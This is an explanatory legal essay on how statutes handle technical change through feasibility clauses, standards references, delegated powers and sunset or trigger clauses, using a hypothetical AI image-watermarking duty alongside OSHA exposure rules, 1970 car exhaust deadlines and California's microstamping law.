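# How AI laws allow for technical change: feasibility clauses, standards, delegated rules and sunset clauses

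## Four ways a statute can allow for technical change

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often impose duties, such as making AI-generated images recognisable or AI systems resistant to attack, before engineers have settled on a way to meet them. Statutes are slow to amend, and a method that works in the year of enactment may be obsolete or broken a few years later. Writers on technology law call this difference in speed the pacing problem. Legislators faced it long before AI, in rules on workplace health, car exhaust and wiretaps, and have mostly responded with four drafting devices: wording that limits a duty to what is feasible, references to outside technical standards, powers for an executive body to change the rules later, and expiry dates.

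In *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) studied the drafts of the European Union's general law on AI. They concluded that a law on such a fast-moving field needs flexible provisions, but that these make it harder to predict what the law will require. Some old statutes do not need such provisions. Larsson and colleagues point out that the Swedish Contracts Act of 1915 still works, although the ways of making a contract have changed enormously. Unlike a duty to mark images, that act's rules on intentions and reasonable conduct do not depend on any one technology.

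### One duty, four drafts

Take an imagined duty, much simpler than the real ones on AI-generated content: "generated images must carry a mark that cannot be removed". The mark might be a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the image that software can detect. Read literally, the sentence may demand something that does not exist. If a skilled person can strip out every known watermark, every provider is in breach from the first day. The legislature could name one particular watermark instead, but the law would then go on requiring it after somebody had published a tool that removes it. Four other drafts try to avoid both results:

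- Feasibility clause: "Generated images must carry a mark that resists removal as far as is technically feasible."
- Standards reference: "Generated images must carry a mark that conforms to Standard 1234."
- Delegated power: "Generated images must carry a mark. The ministry shall set by regulation how well the mark must resist removal, and may amend that regulation."
- Sunset clause: "Generated images must carry a mark that cannot be removed. This section expires after five years unless the legislature renews it."

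Each draft leaves the technical decision to someone other than the legislature that passes it. Under the feasibility clause, a regulator decides what engineers can achieve, and a court decides if there is a dispute. Under the standards reference, a committee of engineers decides, and under the delegated power, a ministry does. The sunset clause keeps the original wording, even if it proves unrealistic, and leaves a later legislature to deal with the problem. Real statutes often combine several of these.

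### Which texts bind

These devices move decisions between kinds of legal text that differ in force. In the EU, regulations, directives and decisions are binding, while recommendations and opinions are not, according to EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also makes binding rules under powers given to it by the legislature, and these rank below legislative acts. A technical standard has legal force only to the extent that a binding text adopts it. Guidelines rank lowest, but Larsson and colleagues note that EU courts take such "soft law" into account, and that supervisors in some sectors, such as banking, expect firms to follow guidelines to show that they comply.

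The ranking in the United States is similar. A statute passed by Congress ranks above the rules that federal agencies make under it, and those rules bind the public. Agencies can also adopt a private standard by citing it in a rule, which is called "incorporation by reference". The Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Document Drafting Handbook* (2011) explains that the cited text then has the same force as the rule. Agency guidance is not binding, so the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, tells them not to cite a standard only in guidance if they want compliance to be mandatory.

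### Feasibility clauses

A feasibility clause limits a duty to what firms can technically do, or to what they can both technically do and afford. For example, a watermark that doubles the cost of generating each image is technically feasible, but a firm could argue that it is not economically feasible. Some EU laws refer instead to the "state of the art", meaning the technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice at a given time, which need not include the newest laboratory results.

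Feasibility clauses also differ in whose ability counts. Suppose that most providers of image generators can apply a robust watermark, but one small company cannot. If the test is what the industry as a whole can do, the small company must buy the technique, develop it or leave the market, but if the test is what the individual firm can do, the company has a defence for as long as it cannot apply the watermark. The single-firm test is easier on newcomers, but each firm holds most of the evidence about its own abilities, and a company that does no research on watermarks can truthfully say it does not know how to make one. An industry-wide test removes that excuse, but it does little to push the most capable firm beyond what its competitors can do unless the requirement is based on the best performer.

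A technology-forcing rule demands more than current technology can deliver, so that industry must develop the technology needed to comply. A requirement for "a mark that cannot be removed" would be such a rule if the legislature meant the words literally and set firms a deadline.

### References to standards

A statute's reference to a standard can be static, pointing to one edition, or dynamic, following the standard as it is revised. The *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU institutions' drafting manual, treats references to other EU acts as dynamic unless the text provides otherwise. For documents that are not EU acts, it advises drafters to state which kind of reference they mean. One of its examples is a rule that laboratories must measure the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes by three methods of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the rule cites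 by number but not by edition. A drafter can make the references static by adding the year.

The guide also warns that nobody can know the content of a rule with a dynamic reference in advance, because it changes whenever the cited text is amended. A further worry with standards is that a private committee can change a legal duty without a vote by the legislature. The guide recommends copying the wording into the act if legislators want to keep control of it.

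When an American federal agency incorporates a document by reference, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the reference to the approved edition and excludes future revisions. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must amend its rule, often after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. ACUS describes this as a significant investment of resources. To limit the delay, some agencies decline to penalise firms that follow a newer edition which the agency judges equivalent or better. Others use "direct final rulemaking", a shortened procedure for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.

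A law can also refer to a standard without making it compulsory. The European Ombudsman traces the EU's practice to the "New Approach" of 1985, which confined product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. A firm that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it is assumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A firm may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. A safe harbour, a related device common in American law, protects those who follow a stated standard or practice from liability.

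### Delegated powers

Delegated rulemaking means that the legislature gives an executive body power to make or change binding rules. In the EU, the Commission often uses this power by adopting a "delegated act". The EU's founding treaties restrict such acts to "non-essential elements" of a law, and the legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. For the image mark, the Commission could perhaps adjust how much cropping or compression a watermark must survive, but the legislature would have to decide whether images need a mark at all.

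Some provisions that look like powers to change the rules are only powers to recommend changes. The AI Act contains both kinds of power. Under the European Commission's text of Article 112, the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses of AI and the list of prohibited practices. It can change the high-risk list itself, by delegated act. For the prohibitions, it can only report to the European Parliament and the Council (the body of member-state governments) and propose an amendment. The Commission has adopted its first report under this provision. The duty to report brings the question before the legislature every year, but the existing list of prohibitions stays in force until the legislature votes to change it.

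### Sunset, review and trigger clauses

A sunset clause makes a law or a power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) traces such clauses in English statutes back to about 1500. Expiry may be automatic, or it may depend on whether the legislature authorises the law to continue. In Australia, a 2003 act ends nearly all rules made under statutes after ten years, unless the law exempts them or somebody defers the date.

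Legislators use sunset clauses for political reasons too. An expiry date can win over opponents who would reject a permanent law, and supporters may have no intention of letting it lapse. Molloy and colleagues cite the American tax cut of 2001, which was due to end in 2010. Its backers began trying to remove the expiry date almost as soon as the law passed. In their own study of emergency laws on terrorism and COVID-19, Molloy and colleagues found that sunset clauses often failed to end contentious measures or bring about serious scrutiny, partly because renewal debates were poorly attended. They conclude that sunset clauses work only with careful drafting and a substantive review. Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers the objection that temporary rules undermine legal certainty by arguing that some temporary uncertainty may be needed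 if laws are to keep up with society.

A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause. It requires someone to examine the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds. Drafters often attach a review clause to a sunset clause so that the legislature has evidence when it votes on renewal.

A trigger clause delays the start of a duty until a stated condition comes true, such as a technology becoming available: "This section applies from the day on which a mark exists that cannot be removed." The difficulty is knowing when that day has come. The *Joint Practical Guide* on EUR-Lex forbids making an act's entry into force depend on a condition that the general public cannot know about, and tells drafters to avoid wording that leaves a provision's starting date uncertain. Official certification that the condition has been met may not satisfy the guide, because its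 own example of bad drafting includes a date that the Commission would fix after finding that the condition was met.

A delayed provision may also never take effect. British statutes commonly need a minister's order to come into force, and in a foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Norton calls provisions that never receive one "law but not law". His example is the Easter Act 1928, which would give Easter a fixed date but which no minister has brought into force.

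### Four questions about any such provision

Provisions that use the same device can work very differently in practice. Four questions bring the differences out.

1. Who decides that the technology has changed?
2. Can the duty move up as well as down?
3. Who must prove that it should move?
4. What applies if nobody acts?

The answer to the first question often depends on who has the expertise, and those with the most may work for the firms that bear the duty. Standards committees are the clearest example. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European committee that writes AI standards draws its experts from industry, society and academia, but a membership rule cannot ensure that all three have equal time and money for the work.

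The requirements under a feasibility clause can become stricter or looser without a vote. Other provisions limit when the rules can be loosened. Article 7(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the Commission to take a use of AI off the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

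Who bears the burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Doubt about whether a robust watermark is feasible helps the provider if the regulator must prove that it is, but supports enforcing the duty if the provider must prove that it is not. The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as shifting the regulatory burden of proof on to public authorities. A provider who departs from the official solution loses that advantage. Under the European Commission's text of Article 41, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if suitable harmonised standards are not produced. A provider who does not follow these specifications must show that its alternative is at least equivalent.

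The last question is easy to overlook because drafters tend to assume that the body with a power will use it. Article 41 permits the Commission to fill the gap but does not require it to. If the Commission does nothing, providers have a general requirement and no official method of meeting it. With a sunset clause, inaction ends the law. Under the European Commission's text of Article 97, the AI Act's delegated powers instead continue by default. They run for five years and then renew automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution may revoke them at any time. A new delegated act takes effect if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more.

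### Two tests

Technical methods can change in two ways that matter for a safety duty. A method may mature, as when a laboratory technique for marking images becomes cheap and reliable. The test of a statute is then whether its duty becomes stricter as the method improves. Or a method may prove fragile, as when somebody publishes a tool that strips out the mark. The duty may then survive, so that firms must find another way to reach the same result, or it may lapse, or it may become a formality that firms meet by applying a mark anyone can remove.

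The table applies both tests to the imagined duty, with static and dynamic references as separate drafts.

| Draft | The method matures | The method proves fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | The duty rises once a regulator or court accepts that firms can use the better mark | The duty sinks to whatever still works, which may be very little |
| Static reference | The duty stays at the level of the old edition | The duty becomes a formality until somebody amends the law |
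| Dynamic reference | The duty rises when the standards body revises its text | The duty survives if the standards body finds a replacement, and is a formality until then |
| Delegated power | The duty rises if the ministry amends its regulation | The ministry can require another method, but the old one stands until it does |
| Sunset clause | The better mark brings compliance closer, but the wording stays the same | The duty remains on paper until the expiry date, then lapses unless the legislature renews it |

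Of the four approaches, only a feasibility clause lets the legal duty become stricter without anyone rewriting a text. It also lowers the duty most directly when a method fails, since a firm can then argue that nothing better is feasible. Much then depends on how a court or regulator interprets "feasible".

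## Feasibility in workplace health and car pollution law

American courts worked out much of the legal meaning of "feasible" in disputes about factory air. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Department of Labor agency that makes binding rules on workplace hazards. For toxic substances, section 6(b)(5) of the act, which OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* reproduces, requires the agency to choose the rule that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material damage to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. Such a rule usually sets an exposure limit, the highest average concentration workers may breathe over an eight-hour shift.

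The wording was a compromise. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, Senator Jacob Javits added a feasibility requirement because the House bill could be read to require absolute safety. Senator Peter Dominick still feared that the text, read literally, would close every business in the country. The final version kept the feasibility limit on the rules and protected workers only from "material" impairment.

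This feasibility clause applies to the agency that writes the rules, OSHA, whereas the words "technically feasible" in the EU's AI Act apply directly to the firms that must mark AI-generated content. Employers must therefore meet the limit in OSHA's rule, and better ventilation technology does not make that limit stricter until OSHA amends the rule.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. The limit for workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm). OSHA cut it to 50 ppm in April by emergency order, but within days a study sponsored by the industry's trade association found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, roughly the lowest level that instruments could detect.

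No plant was known to have reached 1 ppm. OSHA's consultant, the firm Foster D. Snell, doubted that makers of vinyl chloride could get average levels below 2 to 5 ppm, or that makers of PVC could get below 10 to 15 ppm. OSHA predicted that plants would in time reach 1 ppm for most jobs most of the time, but admitted that every forecast, including its own, was largely conjecture.

The manufacturers sued and lost. The Second Circuit held in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975) that OSHA "is not restricted by the status quo" and may issue rules that require firms to develop new technology. The court noted that the industry had also called 50 ppm impossible, and had then made large improvements within weeks. Goodrich told OSHA that it had cut average levels in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

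The court also relied on a fallback in the rule, which required employers to supply respirators where engineering could not bring the gas down to 1 ppm. The judges concluded that engineering and respirators together could certainly achieve the goal. The case was easier than it looked because respirators already existed. ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a commentary in a law reporter, observed that the opinion dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. The decision established that OSHA could force industry to improve its technology, but left open how much evidence the agency needed.

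### The tests in the lead case

A more exact answer came from OSHA's 1978 rule on lead, which cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The rule covered more than 40 industries. Employers could rely partly on respirators at first, but within one to ten years they had to meet the limit through ventilation, enclosed machinery and other engineering measures, and through safer working practices.

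In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981), the D.C. Circuit noted that OSHA's earlier rules were circular. They required employers to install only "feasible" controls, so it was hard to see how any of the rules could be infeasible. The court therefore required OSHA to show that a rule is feasible before it takes effect, and let employers raise feasibility again afterwards, with the burden of proof on them.

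When somebody challenges a new rule, OSHA must show two things:

- Technological feasibility: there is a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA may point to equipment already in use, or to equipment that engineers have conceived and could plausibly refine before the deadline.
- Economic feasibility: OSHA has made a reasonable estimate of the costs, and these are unlikely to threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry. The rule may still ruin some marginal firms.

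The agency needs "substantial evidence" for both, which is less than certainty. It does not have to identify the one device that will work, but to protect firms from paying for bad guesses, it must show that the technology would significantly reduce exposure even if it fell short of the limit.

Once OSHA has met this burden, courts presume that the industry can comply. An employer who faces a penalty can still argue that the limit is impossible for a particular operation, or for the whole industry, but must prove it. An employer who needs more time can ask for a temporary exemption of up to a year, which OSHA can renew twice. If a whole rule proves unworkable, employers can petition for a new one, and the court suggested that OSHA might then have no discretion to refuse.

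The initial test therefore applies to the industry as a whole, and individual firms get a narrower defence later. The court quoted an earlier opinion by Judge Carl McGowan, who thought it consistent with the act for an employer to go out of business after lagging behind its competitors on safety. An employer that cannot meet a limit must still install every feasible control and use respirators to make up the difference. This duty can become stricter as equipment improves, even though the limit stays the same.

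The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the lead rule, but told OSHA to reconsider its feasibility for a number of industries.

### Cotton dust and cost-benefit analysis

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", a breathing disorder that can become permanent. At least 35,000 current and former mill workers, or one in twelve, had its most disabling form, according to estimates before the U.S. Supreme Court. In 1978 OSHA set limits of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for making yarn, 750 for weaving and 500 for most other work. A union had asked for 100, which OSHA rejected as beyond the industry's technical ability. The industry had proposed 500 for yarn.

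Textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. The majority began with the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it placed workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable.

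Two further arguments supported that reading. First, when Congress wants an agency to compare costs with benefits, it usually says so, as it did in the Flood Control Act of 1936. Second, a cost-benefit test would have overridden the feasibility clause. If the test favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms but firms could achieve 500, OSHA would have to choose 1,000, even though the act required it to protect workers as far as feasible.

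The Court still considered whether the industry could survive the costs, but it accepted rough evidence on this point. OSHA put the total cost at $656.5 million, using an industry study based on somewhat weaker limits. The agency reasoned that the study overstated costs in other ways, and said it could not be more precise because the industry had withheld data. The majority found this reasonable, noting that a research contractor had examined a stricter proposal costing $2.7 billion and found no serious threat to the industry as a whole.

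In a 1980 case on the solvent benzene, four justices concluded that OSHA, before considering feasibility, must find that a rule is needed to remedy a "significant risk" to health (quoted in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 1983). Courts have since treated this as a requirement. To tighten a limit, OSHA must therefore show that the existing level of exposure still poses a significant risk, not just that better equipment makes a lower limit possible.

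### What compliance cost

Judges had to rule on these forecasts before anyone knew whether they were right. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared OSHA's forecasts with what happened under eight rules, five on health and three on safety. Three of the comparisons came from published studies, and the office commissioned research for the other five. The selection favoured controversial and difficult rules, so the results do not represent OSHA's work as a whole.

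The table lists the five health rules. For lead, ethylene oxide (a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment) and formaldehyde, the researchers studied only one of the affected industries.

| Rule and industry | Change in limit | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974), makers of the gas and of PVC | 500 to 1 ppm | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
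| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | 1,000 to 200 micrograms for yarn | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead (1978), smelters of scrap lead | 200 to 50 micrograms | About $150 million in capital | At most $20 million by early 1994, without full compliance |
| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | 50 to 1 ppm | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more than predicted |
| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | 3 to 1 ppm | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |

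The vinyl chloride industry complied within 18 months of the rule, mostly through measures that OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks and automating production. But within a year, companies had also commercialised a "stripping" process that improved the manufacture of PVC while reducing exposure, and its developers earned money by licensing it. The $1 billion forecast came from OSHA's consultant, and the agency published no figure of its own.

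The cotton dust limit fell by less than the table suggests. According to the Supreme Court, the old limit counted all dust and the new one only fine particles. In many operations the old limit equalled about 500 micrograms on the new scale, so the cut was closer to 60% than 80%. The rule was also not the only reason the mills modernised. Foreign competition was pushing them to buy faster machines, which also produced less dust. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that severe respiratory disease fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1% as mills complied.

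The office judged that OSHA had been right about technological feasibility in seven of the eight cases and about economic feasibility in six. Four of the rules went to court on these questions, and OSHA won each time. Its cost estimates were much less accurate, partly because of the legal test. To satisfy judges, OSHA preferred to rely on conventional equipment with a documented record. For example, it assumed that foundries would add ventilation, but most switched to resins containing less formaldehyde.

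That caution also affected the limits OSHA set. The office found that OSHA paid little attention to emerging technology, and that at least one of the eight rules might have been stricter if it had. OSHA acknowledged that its ethylene oxide limit left a significant risk, but believed no lower limit was feasible. Better instruments for measuring the gas appeared soon afterwards and undermined that judgement. A feasibility clause can set a duty too low when the evidence has to come from methods firms already use.

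OSHA made the opposite error with lead smelting, where it expected new processes to make the 50-microgram limit achievable. The only American scrap smelter using one of these processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process never left the development stage. The price of lead also collapsed. In 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms. Their low spending reflects this failure to comply, so it doesn't show that compliance was cheap. Lead levels in workers' blood still fell markedly because of respirators, better hygiene and less lead in the wider environment. The duty to install feasible controls remained in force, but inspectors tolerated very slow progress towards the limit.

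In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use sensors to start mechanical presses if an independent body certified each system. European factories already used the sensors successfully, but almost no US factories adopted them, because potential certifiers feared lawsuits and saw too little business to justify the risk.

### The limits of 1971

The same act also contains a different way of setting limits. Section 6(a) told OSHA to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus standards", which private bodies had written, unless a standard would not improve safety. OSHA could do this without the usual notice and hearings and without proving that each limit was feasible. The power lasted two years and gave the new agency hundreds of limits almost at once.

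Some limits were already behind current advice when OSHA adopted them. According to the D.C. Circuit, a professional association of industrial hygienists lowered its recommended maximum for lead from 200 to 150 micrograms in 1971. OSHA adopted 200 that same year because the American National Standards Institute's consensus standard used that figure. The law had in effect made a static reference, so only a new OSHA rule could change the legal limit.

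The limits had no expiry date, so they stayed in force after OSHA's power to adopt limits quickly had expired. To replace one, OSHA had to go through section 6(b), which required evidence on risk and feasibility. By 1989 it had issued only 24 rules on specific substances and three general health rules this way, according to ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992).

That year the agency tried to catch up with one rule covering 428 substances. The rule raised one limit and left 51 unchanged (OSHA, 1993), so it tightened or introduced the other 376. Industry groups sued over particular limits and the method, and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, sued arguing that some of the protection was too weak.

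In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule. It held that OSHA could cover many substances in one document but had to support each limit separately. The agency had to show, with more than "mere conclusory statements", that existing exposure to each substance posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new limit.

The judgment also removed limits that nobody had challenged. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect", but that the court should have left those limits in force. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards* explains that OSHA resumed enforcing the earlier limits on 22 March 1993.

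OSHA has since had little success in replacing them. In 2014 it asked the public how it might update its limits (ISHN, *OSHA moves forward on updating PELs*, 2014). The next year its head, David Michaels, called the limits "dangerously out of date". ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reported that 95% had not changed since 1971. A federal advisory council made the same complaint in FACOSH's *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor on the Adoption* (2019).

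OSHA had delegated power to revise all of these limits, but each revision took substantial work and there were hundreds of substances. The old limit applies until OSHA finishes revising it, so delay favours firms that would have to spend money to meet a stricter one.

### A fixed deadline for cars

For car exhaust, Congress set the limits itself. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars, by the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed. By the 1976 model year, nitrogen oxides had to be 90% below the actual emissions of 1971 cars. No production car could meet these limits at the time, but the act fixed the deadlines in advance, unlike laws that take effect only when a technology arrives.

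It did include a safety valve. Manufacturers could apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension, but the EPA could grant it only on four conditions:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The manufacturer had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The manufacturer had established that effective technology was not available in time.
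- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, did not show that such technology was available.

In 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the first applications. He expected the catalytic converter, which turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, to be ready. Almost all of the companies' test cars had failed to meet the standards, but the EPA adjusted the results and predicted that production cars would pass.

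In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent back the EPA's refusal to suspend the standards for a year. The court agreed that manufacturers had to prove that the technology was unavailable. But once they had produced their test results, the EPA had to show that its contrary prediction rested on a reliable method, and the court found the agency's assumptions too weakly supported. The court also compared the consequences of a mistake either way. Wrongly refusing a suspension might severely disrupt car production, while a year's delay would do comparatively little damage to air quality. The court accepted that buyers might have less choice of models and engines, as long as the industry could meet the basic demand for new cars.

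Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973, but he set interim standards for 1975, with stricter ones for California. Manufacturers then fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars of the 1975 model year, the year Congress had originally chosen. The EPA had required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel, since lead ruins the catalyst.

The full 90% cuts took longer because the EPA and Congress delayed them further. The hydrocarbon standard applied from the 1980 model year and the carbon monoxide standard from 1981, with some waivers. In 1977, Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide standard from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. The fixed target and the burden on manufacturers brought a new technology into mass production, but the EPA and Congress postponed the deadlines when the whole industry was at risk of missing them.

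### Is feasibility the right test?

The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue against this approach in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010). In their view, a regulator that considers only what an industry can bear ignores how much good a rule does. A rich industry may have to spend heavily to remove a small risk, while a poor one may go on causing great harm because stricter rules would close its plants. They also see no principled way to decide how many closures are too many. They want agencies to compare costs with benefits instead, and to count the harm of unemployment among the costs.

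David Driesen, also a law professor, defends what he calls the feasibility principle in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005), and answered Masur and Posner in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). Driesen argues that cancer or lung disease devastates particular people, while the cost of preventing it is usually spread thinly among customers and shareholders. When plants close, however, the burden falls heavily on the workers who lose their jobs. Driesen therefore considers it reasonable to demand as much protection as possible short of widespread closures. Driesen adds that regulators often cannot put a reliable figure on the benefits.

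The vinyl chloride case supports Driesen's argument. About 6,500 people worked in the plants that made vinyl chloride and PVC, so the predicted cost of $1 billion was roughly $150,000 per worker in 1974 dollars. A regulator who compared that sum with an uncertain number of future cancers might well have chosen a weaker limit. The actual cost was about $35,000 to $43,000 per worker. No expert could name a safe level of exposure, so any estimate of the benefits would also have been largely guesswork. Bad cost forecasts can mislead a feasibility test too, and OSHA reached the right answer only because it disbelieved its consultant.

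Masur and Posner make the stronger argument about lead smelting. The feasibility test gave the least protection to workers in a struggling industry with some of the highest exposures, and the act did not let OSHA weigh the harm to those workers against the value of keeping the plants open. Their opposite worry, that the test allows expensive rules against trivial risks, is less persuasive since the benzene case, because OSHA must now find a significant risk before it regulates.

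OSHA's mass update of its 1971 limits failed because the agency had to prove risk and feasibility for each substance, so the limits stayed frozen. This is evidence against Driesen's principle as American courts apply it. But a full cost-benefit analysis would have required even more of OSHA, which would also have had to estimate the value of the benefits for all 428 substances.

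## Mandates that wait for a technology to exist

OSHA and the EPA had to predict whether an industry could comply by a set date, and companies challenged those predictions in court. Under a trigger clause, the duty begins only once the technology is available, which seems to remove the need for such predictions. Firms never face a rule they cannot yet meet, and the legislature does not have to act again when the technology arrives. Two American states and the United Kingdom have found that how well these clauses work depends largely on what counts as "available" and on who gains if the duty never begins.

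### Microstamping in California

A microstamp is a tiny code that a pistol presses into each cartridge case as it fires. Police who find an empty case at a crime scene could read the code and identify the gun. Since 1999 California has kept a roster of handguns that firms may make, import or sell there, and the state's Department of Justice tests new models before listing them. In 2007 the legislature added a microstamping requirement, which the Supreme Court of California quotes in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018). New semiautomatic models had to carry their make, model and serial number in at least two places inside the gun and print them on every case. Models already on the roster were exempt.

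The requirement was to start on 1 January 2010 if the department certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer without patent restrictions. One company owned the patent, and legislators feared that it would control the supply. A board member had promised a free licence, so the bill's author added the certification condition as a check on that promise. The statute did not require anyone to determine whether manufacturers could build a pistol that stamped its cases legibly.

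The department issued the certificate on 17 May 2013, more than three years after the planned start. From then on, a new semiautomatic model needed microstamping to join the roster. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2023), which summarises a later federal case, reports that 32 semiautomatic pistols had joined the roster while new models needed only two other features, a loaded-chamber indicator and a device that stops the gun from firing without its magazine. After 2013, no manufacturer in the world made a gun with microstamping. Smith & Wesson said in 2014 that it would withdraw some guns from California rather than comply, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.

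Manufacturers were able to refuse because they could keep selling their older models. Any firm that produced a compliant pistol would have had the only new semiautomatic in the state, yet none tried to gain that advantage. The refusal is consistent with two explanations. The technology may not have worked well enough, or the industry may have preferred a market without new models to proving that the mandate was practicable.

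### The 2018 ruling on impossibility

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, sued the state. It relied on a sentence in California's Civil Code of 1872: "The law never requires impossibilities." A trial court dismissed the case, but the Court of Appeal would have let the association try to prove that compliance was impossible, and would have allowed judges to strike down the requirement if it succeeded.

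The state Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2018. At this stage of the case it had to assume that nobody could comply, and it still upheld the statute. Justice Goodwin Liu explained that courts may use the sentence in the Civil Code to interpret other laws, but not to cancel them. A court may read an exception into a statute if the legislature would have wanted one, as when California judges excused an irrigation district from drainage works that would have ruined it.

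Liu found no exception for impossibility here either. The legislature had made the duty depend on a certificate from the department, and courts could not add an exception once the department had issued it. The association could have challenged the certificate itself or made a constitutional claim, but it had done neither.

Justice Ming Chin agreed with the result but objected to the last step of the court's reasoning, in which it deferred to an official finding on feasibility. He was right that no official had made one. The certificate covered only patents, and the department had no authority to decide whether compliance was possible and had not tried to, as the state's lawyer had acknowledged at the hearing.

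The association's lawyer, Larry Keane, told the Star Tribune that it had only wanted to block enforcement until the technology caught up. The state called microstamping "emerging" and argued that legislators often pass laws to make industries innovate. A group of environmental law professors filed a brief supporting the state. Their concern is clear from the title of a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018). If the association had won, manufacturers could have asked California courts to cancel any technology-forcing rule, using evidence largely from their own laboratories.

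The microstamping law put less pressure on firms than the car exhaust standards of 1970, which applied to all new cars. In 2020 the legislature tried to increase the pressure. It reduced the requirement to one stamp per case and ordered the department to remove three older models from the roster for every new one it added, according to *California Attorney General Declares Microstamping Is Viable* (2025), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. But no older models would be removed under this rule as long as nobody submitted a new one, so manufacturers with many old models had another reason not to submit any.

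### California's second attempt

In 2023 a federal judge ruled against the roster's feature requirements, this time on constitutional grounds. That September, California enacted a new microstamping law. The law, *Senate Bill No. 452* (LegiScan, 2023), removes microstamping from the roster rules and sets up a separate series of steps for the Department of Justice.

| Statutory date | Step | Result so far |
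|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Investigate whether microstamping is technologically viable | Department found it viable on 18 July 2025 |
| 1 September 2025 | Publish performance standards | Standards are in the state's regulations |
| 1 January 2026 | Begin accepting licence applications from component makers | Department has set out an application procedure |
| 1 July 2026 | Fund at least one licensed producer to supply components at reasonable cost | No announcement by early August 2026 |
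| 1 July 2027 | Decide whether components or microstamping pistols are commercially available | Still to come |
| 1 January 2028 | Dealers may sell only microstamping semiautomatic pistols, if the department has found either available | Still to come |

The viability finding concerns engraved firing pins, the small parts that strike a cartridge to fire it. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* describes these pins as able to print a unique code on cartridge cases. The finding supports the claim that microstamping can work but does not show that manufacturers were bluffing in 2013, when the law required a code from two places in the gun.

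Gun makers have much less control over whether the new condition is met. A dealer or gunsmith may fit an engraved pin and certify the pistol, so the department can find that components are available even if no manufacturer builds a microstamping gun. The department must also pay someone to make the parts. If the sales ban begins, it will cover old designs too, except for pistols made or delivered to dealers before 2028 and private sales arranged through a dealer. A manufacturer that refuses to cooperate could lose most of its Californian market unless dealers or gunsmiths convert its guns.

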